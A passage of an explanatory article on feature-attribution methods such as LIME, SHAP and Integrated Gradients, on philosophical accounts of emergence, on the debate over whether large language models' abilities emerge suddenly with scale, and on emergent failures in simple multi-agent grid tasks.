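# Emergent behaviour and the limits of feature-based and local explanations of AI systems

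## What feature attributions, local approximations and emergence are

A feature attribution is a set of scores that divides one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. If a model estimates the probability of default from a loan application, the attribution gives one score to the applicant's income and another to the size of the loan. A local approximation, or local surrogate, is a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that imitates the complex one for inputs close to a single case. Its weights then serve as feature attributions. Both methods come from explainable AI, the field that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of opaque models.

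Emergence is an older idea from philosophy and physics, and concerns properties that a whole has but its individual parts lack. Researchers now describe some behaviour of large language models (networks that learn to continue text), and of groups of programs that run on them, as emergent. However, the most familiar explanation tools still score the parts of one input by their contribution to one output.

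### The form that the scores share

The model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a single number f(x), such as a probability or a price. The input has n features, x₁ to xₙ, which might be the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. A feature's contribution is always a difference between an output with the feature and an output without it, so every method needs a value to replace a missing feature. That value comes from the baseline r, a reference input that represents absence, such as a black image or an average customer.

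Most methods give each part i a score φᵢ and aim at a property that computer scientists call completeness and game theorists call efficiency. The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(r)

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction with the same kind of formula:

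g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here z is a mask, a list of zeros and ones in which zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φ₀ is the output when every part is absent. The formula has no term that involves two parts at once. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the methods that use this formula, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that none is free of assumptions. The methods differ in how they calculate each φᵢ and in what they substitute for an absent part.

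### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) requires only the model's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) sets out the procedure for any classifier.

1. List the words of the sentence. A mask z now stands for a version of the sentence with some words deleted. Write h(z) for that version.
2. Draw many random masks, perhaps 5,000, and run the model on each shortened sentence to get f(h(z)).
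3. Weight each sample by its nearness to the original, so that a sentence with one word missing counts for more than a sentence with nine missing.
4. Fit a weighted sum g(z) = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ to the outputs. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(h(z)) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum Σ runs over the sampled masks. The squared bracket is the simple model's error on one sample. The nearness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered input and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the explanation at K words by making Ω(g) zero for an explanation with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for a longer one.

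The parts of an input that LIME scores can differ from the features the model uses. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, while the explanation covers only whether each word is present. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what LIME can explain. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent image patches can express the reason, because the tint covers all of them. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x, no weighted sum will approximate it well, but one can measure the error on the samples and report it with the scores.

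### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing the joint earnings of a team. Let the members arrive one at a time and credit each with the rise in the total at the moment of arrival. What a member adds may depend on who is already there, so average over all possible orders. To apply the rule to a model, treat the input features as the members and let v(S) be the output when only the features in a set S are present:

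φᵢ = Σ (|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, the exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1), and S ∪ {i} is the set S with i added. The last bracket is therefore what i adds to S. The fraction before it is the probability that, when features are added in random order, exactly the features in S come before i.

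SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's name for this rule when it is used to explain predictions. They proved that the Shapley values are the only scores in the shared form above that have three properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent part gets zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every context. LIME with its original settings violates the first property, the third, or both. Dropping Ω and replacing the nearness weight with (n − 1) / (C(n, |z|) · |z| · (n − |z|)) makes the same regression, run over all masks, return the Shapley values exactly. Here |z| is the number of ones in the mask, and C(n, |z|) is the number of masks with that many ones.

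There are 2ⁿ sets to try, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features, so software usually works from a sample of the sets. A harder problem is how to define v(S) when inputs are correlated. Suppose the inputs include a loan amount and a monthly repayment, and we want to remove the repayment. One option is to draw repayments at random from the whole dataset, but this produces huge loans with tiny repayments, which no customer ever had. The other is to draw only repayments that fit the known loan, but then a column the model never uses can get a score because it is correlated with one the model does use. The two versions agree only if the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the second version and then approximated it by assuming independence, which amounts to the first.

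### Integrated Gradients

Attributions for a neural network can also use gradients. The gradient of f with respect to xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly. The gradient at x can be zero even for an input that plainly matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that equals x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. Moving from the baseline 0 to the input 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero.

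Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, is to collect the slope all along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point r + α(x − r) moves along the line from r to x. The gradient with respect to feature i at that point is ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the integral averages it along the line. Multiplying this average slope by xᵢ − rᵢ, the change in feature i, gives an amount of output. In the one-variable case, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The change in the feature is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in output.

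In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and would also hold for a curved path. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles.

The choice of baseline is a matter of judgement. Sundararajan and colleagues call a black image natural for object recognition. Sarpong and Commey think a baseline of zeros is almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. One reason to doubt a black baseline is that any black pixel in the photograph has xᵢ − rᵢ = 0 and so scores zero, even if its blackness is what identifies the object.

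### One function under all three methods

The function f = 2a + 3b outputs 5 for the input a = b = 1 and 0 for the baseline a = b = 0, so there are 5 units to divide between a and b.

LIME has four masks to sample from. The model returns 5 with both inputs present, 2 with only a, 3 with only b, and 0 with neither. The weighted sum 2z₁ + 3z₂ fits all four without error, so LIME chooses it whatever the nearness weights are, as long as the cap K is at least 2 and LIME can keep both inputs. For the Shapley value, a adds 2 and b adds 3 in both possible orders, so the averages are 2 and 3. For Integrated Gradients, the slopes are 2 and 3 at every point of the line and each input changes by 1, so the scores are again 2 and 3, which sum to 5.

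The three methods agree because the function is additive, meaning it is the sum of one term that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. The contribution of a is therefore the same whatever the value of b. The terms need not be linear. If we replace 2a with a², all three methods return 1 and 3. The scores still depend on the baseline. With a = 1 and b = 0 as the baseline, the scores for the original function become 0 and 3, because a equals its baseline value. The methods may disagree once the formula contains a term such as a × b, where the contribution of a depends on b.

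### What such scores are good for

Scores of this kind are suited to the narrow but often useful task of identifying which parts of a particular input an output depended on, compared with a particular baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Judging by accuracy alone, people would have trusted a model that had learned a quirk of message headers.

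How reliable a ranking of inputs is depends on the data. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports stable rankings on a conventional classification task, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical order). Krishna and colleagues, whose study Sarpong and Commey cite, compared six methods' explanations of the same prediction on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey attribute much of this kind of disagreement to settings, because methods with different baselines or notions of absence compute different quantities and should not be expected to match.

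In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino generated data from a known weighted sum of 50 columns, fitted four kinds of model, and compared the rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other tools with the true weights. They repeated the test 500 times. With independent columns, the agreement was close to perfect. With a median correlation of only about 0.20 between columns, typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. Some of that drop may come from the models rather than the tools, since a fitted model can rely on a column that is correlated with the true driver, and a correct attribution would then report that column. Either error can mislead somebody who wants to know what drives defaults in the world. The scores describe a model, and reading them as causes in the world requires a separate causal argument.

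Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models "largely an open problem". The same prompt can yield different texts on different runs, gradients take a lot of computation for models of that size, and it is unclear whether to score word fragments, phrases or documents.

### Inputs and internals, models and agents

The word "feature" can also refer to an internal feature, which is a pattern in a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that represents something. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes such features as the variables of the model's computation. They are generally not single neurons or parameters, so researchers have to postulate them and then look for evidence. An attribution over input features can show that the word "not" mattered in a film review, but explaining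 what the network did with the word requires studying its internal features.

The model, which is the function f, also differs from the system around it. That system may add standing instructions, a memory, a search engine and the code that decides when to call the model again, and a fault in any of these can spoil the result even if f is unchanged. An agent is a system in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Chaduvula and colleagues contrast a single prediction y = f(x) with an agent's trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁ and so on, where s is the agent's internal state, a its action and o what it observes. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. They distinguish static predictors from agents by what people evaluate, so a network that loops internally still counts as a static predictor if people judge it on one output.

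In a multi-agent system, several agents affect one another by sending messages or through something they share, such as a market or a set of files. These interactions can produce a price or a consensus that does not appear in any single agent's trajectory.

### Senses of emergence

Philosophers usually distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy links weak emergence to unpredictability, and strong emergence to irreducibility and to the whole's causal influence on its parts. Scientists often use the term "emergence" more loosely.

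In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one can start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that studying them is as fundamental as any other research. His best example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperature, which physicists took 30 years to explain after they had all the laws they needed.

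Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system whose parts change state by a rule and whose large-scale states are made up of the states of its parts. He calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step after step. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino, a certain pattern of five live cells, grows for ever was to let it run. He insisted that even an unlimited calculator would have to simulate it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's 2013 objection that a definition based on what one can derive concerns knowledge and not the world.

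Strong emergence has stricter conditions, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor (1994): the property depends on the parts, no part has it, it is more than an arrangement of the parts, and it acts directly on how they behave. Bedau found this "uncomfortably like magic", because the causal power cannot, by definition, come from the combined action of the parts. He also noticed that its defenders kept citing the same two authors from some 25 years earlier. Few people apply strong emergence to software. Anyone who has a network's weights can compute each step from input to output, which leaves no separate causal role for the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that these low-level facts determine everything about the network, and they use "emergent" for phenomena that the facts determine but don't make apparent. This is close to Anderson's position.

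AI researchers also use the term "emergent ability" for a skill reported as absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. Because the term describes a difference between models, examining a single output cannot show whether an ability is emergent in this sense.

One can still compute feature scores for a weakly emergent system. For example, one could take the five starting cells of the R pentomino as input features and the number of live cells after 1,000 steps as the output, then work out a Shapley value for each cell. The five values would add up to the difference between the output and its baseline, but they would do little to explain why the pattern throws off gliders, the small shapes that travel across the grid. The full simulation may not help much either, since Bedau warns that such derivations can be too detailed to take in and can hide a simpler large-scale explanation.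 How useful an explanation is therefore depends a good deal on its target, the fact one wants to account for. The target may be one output, an ability, a whole run or the outcome of a group. The remaining question is which of these targets input scores cannot explain, and what can explain them instead.

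## Abilities that appear as language models grow

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey led by Google researchers, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the now-standard definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. They argue that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. The claim stood out because language models' average error in predicting the next piece of text falls along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On some tasks, however, scores stayed at chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it.

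### The reported jumps

Wei and colleagues plotted scores from several families of models against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In most tests, the model got a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training. One benchmark tested addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. The score of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at 10²³ operations, in the version with 68 billion parameters.

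The second curve is for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including history, law and mathematics. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations, did much better. Some prompting techniques also helped only in larger models. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

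Scores that stayed flat as models grew turned out to be weak evidence of a permanent limit. The largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters, without the major changes they had suggested.

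Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a model of a particular size. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) scored near chance. The researchers thought better training data and differences in architecture might explain these results, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to test each factor separately.

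### How an all-or-nothing metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose that the average error per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The chance p of getting one token right then rises smoothly too:

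p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0

Now suppose that the test gives a point only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is roughly

accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of 10 tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
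| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The middle column goes from near failure to near success while the model's accuracy on each token improves by less than a quarter. The last column, L × (1 − p), falls in proportion to the error rate per token. A small test increases the contrast. If p is 0.5, the model gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test with 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, and claim only that treating them as independent gives curves of the right shape.

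The argument works quite well for three-digit addition, one of the most quoted examples. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats the finding of Ganguli and colleagues (2022) that accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If we treat the answer as three independent digits, the chance of getting each digit right is the cube root of the accuracy, or about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. That is a gain of about 19 percentage points per doubling of size over the first interval and 13 over the second, so the apparently sudden rise is, if anything, the slower one. There is also no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of nearly four doublings. The calculation is rough, since real tokens need not be single digits, but it shows that the three scores are weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

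Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models. They kept the models' outputs and changed only the metric, from exact accuracy to token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must change to reach the correct answer. Under the new metric, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact accuracy.

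They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that was the source of many of the claims. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence, and over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The 92% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since a common metric will account for more claims of any kind. In their last test, they deliberately made simple image networks appear to acquire an ability suddenly by choosing a sharp metric.

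Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for AI research, that bigger models do better but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. If he is right, researchers would need to explain only a gradual rise in the probability of correct tokens, because the scoring rule would account for the sudden jumps in measured ability.

### Objections to the softer metrics

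Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' probability for the correct answer improved with size even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they called the metric "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only chooses among given answers. Compounding errors over many tokens cannot explain a jump in a one-letter answer. For those tasks, the objection has to rely on the threshold in multiple-choice grading, which gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability.

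A softer metric can also fail to measure what people care about. In an example from Berti and colleagues, answering 4237 + 5487 with 2724 is only one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but off by 7,000. Wu and Lo (2024) examined a word-unscrambling task in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Token edit distance hardly separated easy questions from hard ones and did not correlate well with exact answers.

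Berti and colleagues also dispute the threshold for emergence in the BIG-Bench analysis. The score divides the range of a model family's results by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, and Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% look like a jump to most people but score only 8.5. That is also below the threshold of 20 that Berti and colleagues suggest, so the measure itself may be the problem.

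Much of this exchange comes from using the word "jump" for both a large change in performance and an abrupt change inside the model. The difference between 8% and 80% correct sums matters to somebody who needs correct sums, whatever happens to the individual digits, but it is little evidence that the model changed abruptly inside. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested.

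### Training loss in place of size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether abilities depend on pretraining loss rather than model size, since a small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large one trained briefly. They therefore plotted abilities against loss instead of size. Pretraining loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

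Researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and used 12 datasets to test copies saved throughout training. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The data, architecture and division of text into tokens stayed fixed. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of size.

On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, and school mathematics problems in both languages), the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then climbed gradually rather than jumping, but the smaller models' flat scores gave no sign of this improvement.

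With the amount of data fixed, a loss threshold implies a size threshold. Du and colleagues use a standard scaling law:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L is the loss, L∞ is the part that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below η, setting L(N) = η gives the critical size:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A model of a given size reaches a different loss when it is trained on different data or for longer, which may be why PaLM succeeded at 62 billion parameters where larger models had failed.

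To answer the objection about metrics, Du and colleagues repeated the two exams with continuous measures, and the threshold remained. They used the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that LaMDA's jumps on several tasks disappeared under the Brier score, but this score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. With four options, a model that always puts 100% on A gets an average of 1.5, while a model that always puts 25% on each gets 0.75, though it knows no more than the first. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA beat chance in the earlier test, but this depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score. They did not repeat the mathematics problems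 with a continuous measure.

A smaller study supports the link with loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tracked the ability to resume a sequence that had appeared earlier in the input. Larger models acquired it after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired it at about the same loss, with one exception in the model labelled "tiny".

But models with equal loss can differ in ability if their training data differs. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to teach it Basque. One version saw only Basque, and the other saw a mix with 20% English. Both ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque text. The version with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, but the Basque-only version made no such gain.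 Within the first 2,000 steps, the Basque-only version had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues say this contradicts Du and colleagues, which seems too strong, since Du and colleagues made their claim for a fixed body of data and warned against comparing losses across different ones. Still, the result shows that loss cannot be the only cause of these abilities.

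Gu and colleagues (2025), also covered in Berti and colleagues' survey, offer a reason why thresholds might exist. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain share of biographies, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. They explain this by the model's limited capacity, which it uses wherever that reduces the loss most. On this account, it uses capacity on the biographies only once it is large enough or they make up enough of the data. The transition also appeared in the loss on biographies held back from training, so an all-or-nothing score cannot have created it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation.

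### Variation between training runs

A weakness of all these curves is that they usually include only one model at each size, because training is expensive. But training depends on a random seed, a number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in the seed.

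In the main experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each size, the results at many sizes fell into two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly could not. As the models grew, the probability of landing in the successful cluster rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

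A hypothetical example shows why. Successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the probability of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6 between two model sizes. The average score over all runs rises from 39% to 56%. But if a laboratory trains only one model at each size, the most likely result is 5% followed by 90%, which it would report as a breakthrough. With a different random seed, it might have seen success at both sizes or at neither.

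Two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the largest loss on any token of the answer, which varies continuously, so exact scoring had not produced the clusters. Successful runs first appeared at three layers of depth, or at two attention heads (the components that relate one token to others) per layer. This was a real threshold, but it came well before most runs succeeded and the most common result jumped.

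Training hundreds of large language models was impractical, so one study took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training with 80 different resets for each mix of data. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing, and the distribution of their losses also had more than one peak (p < 0.001). Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all reached that level at 10%. However, resetting layers only imitates independent training, and the scores in large part measure whether a model has learned to reply with a letter.

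In the grammar experiment, small models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure, which is correct for English, and one based on word order. New sentences then showed which rule a model had learned. Three-layer models scored around 70%, in a single cluster. At six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Both groups had learned a rule and applied it consistently, so an average over those runs would be close to hardly any model's actual score.

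Berti and colleagues report, however, that Sun and Wang (2025) compared 1,186 existing models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. The curves rose and fell gradually. This result does not rule out sharp jumps, because the models differed in architecture, data and training, and jumps at different sizes could average out into a smooth curve, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment.

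The thing to be explained also changes, from the finished model to the procedure that trained it. If an ability appears in 40% of training runs, that percentage is a property of the training procedure, and one could examine every internal feature of a successful model without learning it.

### A demand for a simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that both sides of the dispute about jumps are discussing the wrong evidence. In the study of complex systems, they say, emergence requires a new description with fewer variables that can replace the detailed one. They give the example of fluid dynamics, where quantities such as mass and pressure are needed to predict a flow of water, and the position of each molecule adds almost nothing because the large-scale variables "screen off" the details. To show emergence in a language model,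 researchers would have to find a small number of internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations. A surprising benchmark score doesn't provide such variables, and emergence need not involve a sudden change.

Bedau's weak emergence depends on the need for simulation, whereas Krakauer and colleagues focus on whether there is a shortcut for predicting the behaviour. A glider in the Game of Life can meet both criteria, since one can predict an undisturbed glider's path without updating each cell, even if only simulation shows where gliders will form.

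They give five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

- Adding components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, into an organisation that has a new description.
- The model forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them.
- It discovers a small set of basic elements from which it builds its representations.
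- What it acquires on one task helps it with different tasks.

Calling an ability emergent requires stronger evidence in a trained system than in a physical one. Identical atoms form a crystal without instruction, but training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually, using text that already contains a great deal of structure, so training may simply have put the ability there. A sudden rise in ability is also weak evidence of emergence, because an ordinary computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last line.

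Krakauer and colleagues find no reported ability of a large language model that clearly counts as emergent. They consider sudden gains with scale, abilities that nobody trained for and internal "world models", and judge the evidence incomplete for all three. OthelloGPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, comes close. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, but later work described it as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network relies on it to choose moves. They also mention a possible example from another study, in which a drop in test loss coincided with a new internal representation of syntax.

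The only example they clearly accept as emergent is a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. In work by Guth and Ménard, the statistical structure of the network's weights changed in kind at the same point as its performance. They reject the better-known "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows, because simple polynomial regression shows the same pattern.

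Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues listed remain untested against it. Meeting the standard requires evidence about internal circuits and how they form, for example during grokking, where a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. A separate proposal is to measure synergy, the information that parts carry only in combination.

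The standard is a good guide to what would count as understanding an ability, but it does not replace the older definition. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people worry about emergence partly because a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning. To address that worry, a developer needs to know whether the model has the skill and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The developer could know both and still lack a simple description of how the skill works.

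### Reasoning models and the jumps of 2026

The 2022 definition compares models of different sizes. Reasoning models make this comparison harder because their developers add reinforcement learning (training by reward) after pretraining and let the model search through possible solutions before it answers. Berti and colleagues describe models trained this way as shifting from carrying out procedures to planning strategy. An ability can then appear without an increase in parameters, and it may depend on how long the model runs.

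Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four families of models on 22 tasks and found that, without examples in the prompt, the models barely beat chance on all but two. They concluded that the supposed emergent abilities mostly came from learning from the prompt. In their survey, Berti and colleagues doubt that this still applies, citing the 87.7% that OpenAI's o3 scored on a set of PhD-level science questions. That score shows how capable a reasoning model can be, but not that the capability arrived suddenly or that size was the cause.

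The same caution applies to large differences between models released in 2026. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a system has to work out unfamiliar interactive environments. If one model fails in almost all of them and its successor succeeds, the successor may be larger, but its developers will probably have changed the training data and the reinforcement learning too. The result also depends on the test harness, the software that presents each situation to the model, stores its notes and passes on its actions. If the same model scores very differently under two harnesses, the difference cannot be due to its size.

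All-or-nothing scores are also more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when tasks are long. If an environment requires 100 correct moves, a system that gets each move right with probability 0.95 will succeed 0.6% of the time. At 0.99 it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 0.999 about 90%. Real systems can often recover from a wrong move, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but a modest gain in reliability could still look like a new ability.

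A jump between two such releases is therefore poor evidence of emergence with scale, even though it is good evidence that the newer system can do more. To isolate scale, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same data by the same method, with several seeds at each size, and test them all in the same harness. Du and colleagues came close to keeping data and method the same across sizes, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained several seeds at each size, but with much smaller models.

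## Behaviour that arises in groups of agents

A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in its data and training as well as its size. When a model is placed in a group of agents, it can stay the same, and the only change is that its outputs become inputs to other agents. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how researchers have built such groups to simulate polarization, information cascades and market panics.

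A group's behaviour counts as emergent only if it differs from what tests of isolated agents predict. If every agent already prefers the same word and they all end up using it, the group's behaviour is just the sum of its members' dispositions. Whether a behaviour counts as emergent therefore depends on how thorough the tests are. A quick test is to ask a single agent for its choice before it has met any others. A more thorough one is to record how that agent responds to every situation it might encounter in the group, then calculate what many such agents would do together. This second test may predict a result that looked surprising after the first.

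The agents in these experiments may produce the same pattern without influencing one another. They could all be following something in their shared training data, the prompt could push each of them the same way, or each could have a bias that the quick test misses. Each explanation needs a different control.

### Agents that succeed alone and fail together

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define emergence as a gap between two specifications. A specification is a test that a system passes if everything it does is acceptable. The global specification F* expresses what the designer really wants from the whole system. An agent usually can't work from F* directly, because it sees only part of its surroundings and nobody can calculate which individual actions would achieve the joint goal. The designer therefore gives each agent i a local specification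 F̂ᵢ, in the form of rewards and observations. Together these make up

F̂ = F̂₁ ∧ F̂₂ ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ

where ∧ means "and". Behaviour is emergent if it satisfies F̂ but not F*, so that every agent meets its own specification and the system still fails.

Their examples are two tasks on a grid, in which an agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for each target it reaches. In one task, two agents should collect all the coins along a quarter circle in as few steps as possible, but each plans as though the other did not exist. In a layout with five coins, both head for the coin at the bottom right. Agent 2 starts nearer and collects all five coins in 20 steps, while Agent 1 follows it along the arc and never gets one. In the other task, two agents have to swap rooms through a single door. They start equally far from it, so they arrive together and block each other until the run ends after 30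 steps.

The chasing occurred in 15 of 20 random layouts, both with agents that calculate a short route and with small neural networks that learn by reinforcement. Altmann and colleagues then changed the local specifications. For example, the learning agents counted a coin as further away if another agent stood on the path to it. With this change, Agent 1 went up to collect two coins while Agent 2 took the other three. The changes saved at least four steps on average across the layouts. At the door, an extra target made one of the learning agents take a detour, and both then reached their goals in an average of 13 steps.

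Running each agent alone and then both together is a sufficient control here, because the learning agents trained separately, without any shared text or prompt, and neither chasing nor blocking can occur with only one agent. However, the definition ties emergence to the designer's wishes. A group that settled on a harmless word for something would show no emergence if the designer had no view on the matter. The chase counts as emergent even though anyone who knew both agents' rules and starting squares could predict it. The definition is therefore more useful for safety testing, where separate tests would miss the fault, than for deciding whether a behaviour is emergent in a philosophical sense.

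### How a group settles on a word

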